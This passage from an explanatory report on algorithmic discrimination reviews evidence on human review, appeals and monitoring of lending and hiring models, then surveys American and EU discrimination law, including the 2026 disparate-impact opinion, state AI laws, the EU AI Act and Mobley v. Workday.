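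*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) offers more encouraging evidence from 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, a Danish job portal where recruiters could use or skip a list of recommended candidates. Kaya and Bogers divided the share of available women selected by the share of available men selected, so a ratio of 1 means equality. When recruiters used the list, the ratio was 0.71 for its top candidates, 0.79 for those they contacted from it, and 0.85 after they added people from their own searches. When they skipped the list, it was 0.81.

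Recruiters chose when to use the list, so the difference between 0.85 and 0.81 may reflect the kinds of vacancy involved. The rise from 0.71 to 0.79 is better evidence that review helped, because both figures describe selections for the same vacancies. Jobindex hides candidates' names, photographs and sex, so recruiters had less opportunity to act on a prejudice than the participants in the two experiments. The recruiters could also look for other candidates instead of choosing from a fixed set.

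Results from courts are mixed. *Man and machine* (2026) describes a study in which judges followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time, but their error rates did not differ significantly, across race and sex, from those of judges without the tool. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites research in which judges' discretion increased racial gaps in pretrial detention. It also cites an experiment in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene when its recommendations were least accurate.

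*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested AI help with reviewing court judgments about debts and found a slight tendency to follow wrong advice. Accuracy differed by at most 2 percentage points between demographic groups. Warnings may not be enough when the advice is biased. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) describes a study by Rhue in which people relied on biased scores for emotions in faces even after learning about the algorithm's fairness problems.

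The bank therefore can't assume that its loan officers will correct the model's mistakes. It could test the officers on old loans whose outcomes it knows, giving them deliberately wrong recommendations for some borrowers in each group. If officers catch 60% of the wrong refusals in group A but only 30% in group B, their review would widen the gap.

### Explanations, appeals and correction

A bank discovers some mistakes only when an applicant complains. A useful explanation of the decision includes details she can check, such as a debt in her credit file that belongs to someone else. The bank can then correct the record and calculate a new score. If the record is accurate but leaves something out, she needs to reach a person who can consider new evidence and change the decision.

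*When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes an American state that used software to decide how much care people with illnesses needed. One question asked about foot problems, and an assessor recorded that a person had none because the person was an amputee. A human decision-maker would have understood the situation at once, but the form had no place to record it.

Explanations can also mislead the people who review decisions. Sargeant and colleagues cite several studies in which people accepted a model's advice more readily when it came with an explanation, whether or not the advice was right. An officer who hears an appeal should therefore review the applicant's evidence before the model's explanation.

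Appeals can widen the relative gap between groups. In the table of 1,000 borrowers, the bank's model would wrongly refuse 50 people in group A and 75 in group B. If half of those in group A appeal but only a fifth of those in group B do, and every appeal succeeds, 25 wrong refusals remain in group A and 60 in group B. The false negative rate falls from 10% to 5% in group A and from 25% to 20% in group B, so creditworthy people in group B go from 2.5 times to four times as likely to be refused as those in group A. The bank could avoid this by reviewing a random sample of refusals in each group, including those nobody appealed. If successful appeals keep revealing the same mistake, the bank should also correct earlier decisions and the model.

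### Monitoring and retirement

Distribution shift can also develop while a model is in use, which is called drift. Each month, the bank can compare features and approval rates with those at launch, but repayments take longer to observe. If its loans last two years, it must wait two years for complete error rates on today's borrowers, and it will never have them for the people it refuses.

The Jobindex study shows why monitoring needs a long record. Jobindex did not retrain its recommendation model for 27 months, but the ratio of women to men among the top candidates rose by about 0.06 over that time, or 0.0021 a month. Kaya and Bogers suggest that the people in the database had changed. When recruiters searched without the model's list, the ratio seemed to rise faster, by 0.0033 a month, but it varied so much that the trend was not statistically significant.

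Small groups are harder to monitor. If the bank checks 50 people from a group each month and finds an error rate of 10%, the plausible range for the true rate is again 4% to 21%. Combining six months of checks narrows the range to between 7% and 14%, but a sudden problem could then go unnoticed for longer. The bank could use monthly figures to decide when to investigate and longer periods to decide whether to retrain the model.

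Monitoring protects applicants only if somebody can act on it. Before launch, the bank can set limits for each group's results, name a person who may suspend the model, and keep enough trained staff to make decisions without it. It should retire the model if retraining cannot bring the results back within those limits, or if the original reason for using it no longer applies.

Retiring a model also affects individuals. In the earlier example of two equally accurate models, replacing one with the other changes the decision for 80 of 1,000 applicants. The bank therefore has to audit the replacement from the beginning. It also has to keep the old model and its records for as long as people can challenge the old model's decisions.

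### Which measures have evidence behind them?

None of the studies described here followed real loan applicants to find out whether a safeguard reduced wrongful refusals. The evidence for each measure is of a different kind:

| Measure | Who can stop or change a decision | Evidence about results |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the proposal and features | Managers and reviewers | Arguments and interviews |
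| Group audit | Usually an executive, or a regulator | Finds gaps but does not close them |
| Search for an alternative model | Usually an executive | Smaller selection gaps on public datasets |
| Abstention | The loan officer | Higher average accuracy on test data, but sometimes lower accuracy for a group |
| Human review | The reviewer | Experiments and field data with mixed results |
| Explanations and appeals | The person who hears the appeal | Arguments and individual cases |
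| Monitoring | The person named to suspend the model | Records of change, but no test of whether monitoring reduces discrimination |

A bank could produce some of the missing evidence itself by giving a second review to a random half of the applicants it refuses and lending to those the reviewers approve. As with the test loans described earlier, the repayments would show how many refusals were wrong and whether the extra loans paid for themselves. Comparing these results by group would show whether the second review narrows or widens the gap in wrongful refusals.

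## What discrimination law permits and requires

An organisation that finds a gap between groups needs to know which corrections are lawful. Under both American and European law, it can be liable if it treats people differently because of a protected attribute, or if it applies one rule to everybody that burdens one group more than another and cannot justify that rule. Neither body of law requires a model to be free of bias or to have the same error rates for every group.

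### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

In American law, disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact means using a practice that looks neutral but disadvantages a group without enough justification. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits both in employment on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

The doctrine of disparate impact comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company required workers to have finished high school or passed an intelligence test. These requirements excluded Black applicants more often than White ones, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court still held the requirements unlawful. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991.

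Suppose an employer's model selects 100 of 200 men for interviews and 70 of 200 women. A disparate-impact claim against the employer would have three steps:

1. The women must show that a particular practice, in this case the model, causes the gap.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity". It could try to prove that people with higher scores do the job better.
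3. If it succeeds, the women can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with a smaller gap. This could be a second model that predicts performance just as well but selects 90 men and 80 women.

An accurate model can therefore pass the second step and fail the third. But business necessity is not a defence to disparate treatment, so the employer that rejected all women because 20% of them would take a long parental leave could not defend itself by showing that the figure was accurate.

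The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in credit, and the Fair Housing Act covers home loans. The Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015. Such claims are less secure for other loans now that the main consumer finance regulator has narrowed its rules.

### The federal retreat

On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel published *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, an opinion for the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII. The opinion concludes that the EEOC's interpretation of disparate impact is unconstitutional. According to the Justice Department, it helps to implement Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed in April 2025 to limit disparate-impact liability.

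The argument is that employers who are liable for unequal results will make decisions based on race to avoid lawsuits. To prevent this, the Office of Legal Counsel would treat a gap only as a way to "smoke out" practices that probably reflect intentional discrimination. It would make each of the three steps easier for employers:

- People who sue would have to prove that the specific practice caused the gap, and that other practices or outside factors did not.
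- An employer would only have to show that the practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks and school test scores would count as job-related unless someone proved otherwise.
- An alternative would have to work just as well, including in cost.

The last change could matter a great deal for learned models. Hays and colleagues found that the model with the smallest gap is often slightly less accurate. On the Office of Legal Counsel's reading, a slight loss of accuracy would be enough reason to refuse the fairer model, and so would a reasonable dispute about whether there was any loss.

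The law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson reject this reading. In the abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026), they argue that Title VII expressly includes the disparate impact standard and that the standard does not require racial proportionality. They also argue that the opinion offers no evidence that the standard forces employers to discriminate.

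They have the better argument about the text, because the 1991 provisions refer to causes, business necessity and alternatives but not to intent. In *Griggs*, the Supreme Court also ruled against an employer that the lower courts had cleared of intentional discrimination. But the Court took an approach similar to the Office of Legal Counsel's in a 2026 voting rights case, *Louisiana v. Callais*, so judges may eventually accept it in employment cases too.

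The opinion guides federal agencies for now, but the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that it does not amend Title VII or bind courts. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) adds that private and state-law claims remain available. An employer that stops testing its model because it no longer expects the EEOC to enforce the rules could still lose a lawsuit by applicants. Former leaders of the agency have called the opinion a risk to employers, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026).

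The EEOC has also begun withdrawing its own documents. The most important are the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of 1978, which explain how to show that a test predicts job performance and are the source of the rule of thumb about ratios below 0.8. SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026) reports that in December 2026 the EEOC approved a final rule rescinding them. The agency's agenda, summarised by the law firm Ogletree, had projected that the change would take effect in January 2027. Employers will lose an official method for checking a model, but the statute will still require them to justify the model.

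In December 2025 the Justice Department also removed parts of its disparate-impact rules under Title VI, which covers programmes that receive federal money, including many hospitals. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion does not address age discrimination, which a separate statute covers.

### State and city laws

States can enforce their own laws when federal agencies withdraw, as Massachusetts did in its settlement with Earnest over the company's student loan model. Several states and cities also have rules specifically for automated decisions.

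New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires employers to get an independent bias audit before using certain automated hiring tools and to repeat it every year. The audit compares selection or scoring rates by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The employer must publish a summary and notify candidates. But the law sets no maximum gap between groups, so an employer could publish results showing that the tool selects one group at half the rate of another and still comply. Applicants could use the published figures to support a claim under another law.

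Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against protected groups in decisions such as hiring. It also bans using postcodes as a proxy for a protected group. California's regulations on automated employment decisions, in effect since October 2025, require employers to keep the relevant records for four years. They also make an employer's bias testing, or lack of it, relevant evidence in a dispute.

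Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, prohibits developing or using a system with intent to discriminate unlawfully. Under the law, a disparate impact alone is not enough to prove that intent. An employer that uses one model in all four places must publish an audit in New York, avoid unjustified effects in Illinois and keep records in California. The Texas law adds little to these duties unless someone meant to discriminate.

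### Direct and indirect discrimination in Europe

European Union law similarly distinguishes between direct and indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating a person less favourably than someone in a comparable situation because of a protected attribute. Employers can justify it only in narrow circumstances, such as when the attribute is a genuine requirement of the job, although the exceptions for age are wider. Indirect discrimination means applying an apparently neutral rule that puts a group at a particular disadvantage. Such a rule is lawful if it serves a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it.

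Direct discrimination does not require a bad motive. In the British case *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a council gave free swimming to people who had reached the state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. Mr and Mrs James were both 61, and only he had to pay. The council wanted to help pensioners, but the House of Lords held that it had directly discriminated against him, because the pension age depended on sex. Using a model could also be direct discrimination if the model relies on a feature that matches a protected attribute this closely, even if its developer deleted the attribute. A weaker proxy, such as a person's district, would more often raise a question of indirect discrimination.

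The EU's necessity test also places a heavier burden on employers than the American one. An employer in the EU has to show that its rule is necessary, which is hard if a fairer model would work as well, and it can't justify the rule by cost savings alone. In the United States, the applicants have to identify the fairer alternative.

EU rules against race and sex discrimination cover services such as loans as well as jobs, but those on age, disability, religion and sexual orientation cover only employment and training. Many national laws offer broader protection.

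### The EU AI Act

These rules apply to the people who make decisions. The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for companies that develop high-risk systems. These include systems used in hiring and in judging individuals' creditworthiness, as well as many medical devices.

Article 10 of the Act requires developers to examine their training, validation and test data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, including those from feedback loops, and to take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. They must also suit the place and setting where people will use the system, so a hospital model trained on one population may need other data before its developer sells it elsewhere.

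The Act's wording allows for the unavoidable errors of learned rules. The Act does not require perfect data, equal error rates or any particular measure of fairness. A developer could comply with Article 10 and still sell a model that an employer cannot lawfully use, because compliance does not show that the employer's rule is necessary.

Checking for bias often requires information that European data protection law restricts. Article 10(5) of the EU AI Act allows developers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, health or religion, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be adequate. They must also limit access to the data, keep them from other organisations, and delete them once the bias is corrected or the storage period ends. Sex and age are not classed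 as sensitive data, so developers can use them under the ordinary data protection rules.

This permission covers finding and correcting bias during development. It does not allow a bank to use an applicant's ethnic origin to decide whether to lend.

The Act originally set most of these duties to begin on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them and allowing more organisations to process sensitive data for this purpose. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the EU's member states agreed in May 2026 to move the start to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. On that timetable, a company selling a hiring model in December 2026 does not yet have to meet Article 10, but the employers who buy it already have to obey the discrimination laws.

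### Which corrections may use protected attributes?

Separate thresholds for each group did best in Cruz and Hardt's comparison, but the law restricts this method most. Since 1991 Title VII has prohibited employers from adjusting scores on employment tests, or using different cutoffs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A model that scores job applicants very probably counts as such a test. A lender that approved members of group B at 70% and refused members of group A at 75% would likewise be treating applicants differently because of their group.

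In Europe, separate thresholds would usually be direct discrimination. EU law permits some positive action. In *Marschall* (1997), the EU's Court of Justice allowed a public employer to prefer a woman over an equally qualified man where women were under-represented, as long as the employer considered each candidate individually. An automatically applied threshold would not meet that condition.

Reweighing uses the protected attribute only in training, and American courts have not settled whether that is lawful. The closest Supreme Court case is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven had discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam on which White candidates did better than others, because it feared a disparate-impact lawsuit. The Court held that this was disparate treatment, because the city had no "strong basis in evidence" for expecting to lose such a lawsuit.

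But the Court said that employers may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. Defenders of reweighing can compare it to designing a test, since reweighing happens before anyone applies. The comparison is weaker if the employer changes its model after seeing which applicants the old one selected.

The Office of Legal Counsel would allow employers much less. It argues that even a neutral action is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. Taken literally, this would rule out reweighing by race and might stop an employer from choosing the fairer of two equally accurate models. Barring that choice is hard to reconcile with the third step of a disparate-impact claim, under which an employer can lose for refusing such an alternative, because Congress is unlikely to have penalised employers for refusing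 to do something unlawful.

| Method | When it uses the protected attribute | American employment law | EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate thresholds | In every decision | Prohibited for the attributes in Title VII | Usually direct discrimination, with narrow exceptions |
| Reweighing | In training | Unsettled | Unsettled, with limits on sensitive data |
| Choosing among equally accurate models | In testing | Has the most support in the statute | Can help to show that the chosen model is necessary |

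An employer that wants to reduce a gap therefore takes the least legal risk if it compares several models before using any of them, picks one that predicts job performance as well as the others, and records its reasons. It still needs to know the sex and race of the people in its test data, and even collecting this information is controversial. The EEOC has required large employers to report the sex and race of their workforce every year for more than half a century. Morenoff (2026), in *Title VII's Classification Bar*, treats this requirement as a problem under the part of Title VII that restricts classifying workers.

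Disability law sometimes requires different treatment. American and EU employers must make reasonable adjustments for disabled applicants, such as extra time or a different test, unless this would be too great a burden. If a video interview model gives a low score to someone whose speech is affected by a stroke, the employer can't defend the score by pointing out that it used the same model for everyone. Disability law comes close to recognising the right to be an exception that Cen and Raghavan propose.

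### Mobley v. Workday

The leading American case on hiring models is against Workday, which sells software that other companies use to process job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday in 2023. *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening* (Hale, 2026) reports his claim that the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers had considered him. One rejection allegedly arrived in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he applied.

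Mobley alleges discrimination based on race, age and disability. Workday denies this and says that its customers make the hiring decisions, and that its tools compare applicants' qualifications with the job's requirements without using protected attributes. If true, this is a good defense against a claim of disparate treatment but a weaker one against a claim of disparate impact, because qualifications can contain proxies for protected attributes. For example, Mobley's degree from Morehouse College is a clue to his race, and the year on a degree is a clue to age.

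In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that the case could go ahead on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. Federal discrimination laws cover an employer's agents as well as the employer. According to the complaint, employers had handed over a traditional part of hiring to Workday by letting its software recommend some candidates and reject others. Lin distinguished this from a spreadsheet or an email program, which an employer might use to carry out decisions it had already made. She rejected the alternative theory that Workday was an employment agency. She also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, so the case depends on disparate impact.

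The EEOC supported Mobley at that stage, relying on AI guidance that it later deleted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. In May 2025 Lin let him pursue the age claim on behalf of other applicants aged 40 or over who choose to join. She found that they were challenging a common policy, the use of Workday's system to "score, sort, rank, or screen applicants". The standard of proof for this preliminary step is low. Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the relevant period, so the group could be very large.

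Workday then argued that job applicants can't bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, pointing out that Congress had tried and failed to amend the law to cover them. Lin rejected the argument in March 2026, noting that the Supreme Court had refused similar ones, according to HR Dive. She also dismissed some claims under California law and one person's disability claim, but allowed the plaintiffs to correct them.

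In June Lin let the revised disability claim and the California claims continue. Workday had objected that some plaintiffs lived outside California, but she held that the alleged connection to the state was sufficient because the company designs and operates the tools there, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. In July she refused to let Workday immediately appeal the ruling on age claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

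None of these rulings decides whether Workday discriminated. *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* explains that in a motion to dismiss, the company argues that it should win even if everything in the complaint is true. Lin has mostly rejected that argument, but Mobley still has to prove his allegations.

More than 100 rejections are not enough to prove discrimination. If every application had an independent 5% chance of success, an applicant would fail 100 times in a row only 0.6% of the time. If the chance was 1%, which is realistic for popular jobs, the applicant would fail 100 times in a row 37% of the time. A shared model could also reject the same person repeatedly because of something unrelated to age, race or disability.

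To prove disparate impact, the plaintiffs must compare outcomes for older and younger applicants with similar qualifications and show that Workday's tools caused any difference. This could be difficult because employers choose their own job requirements and may use the tools differently. Workday could then defend the age claim by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, which is easier than proving business necessity. The plaintiffs must also still prove that Workday acted as the employers' agent, because the 2024 ruling assumed that the complaint described the software correctly.
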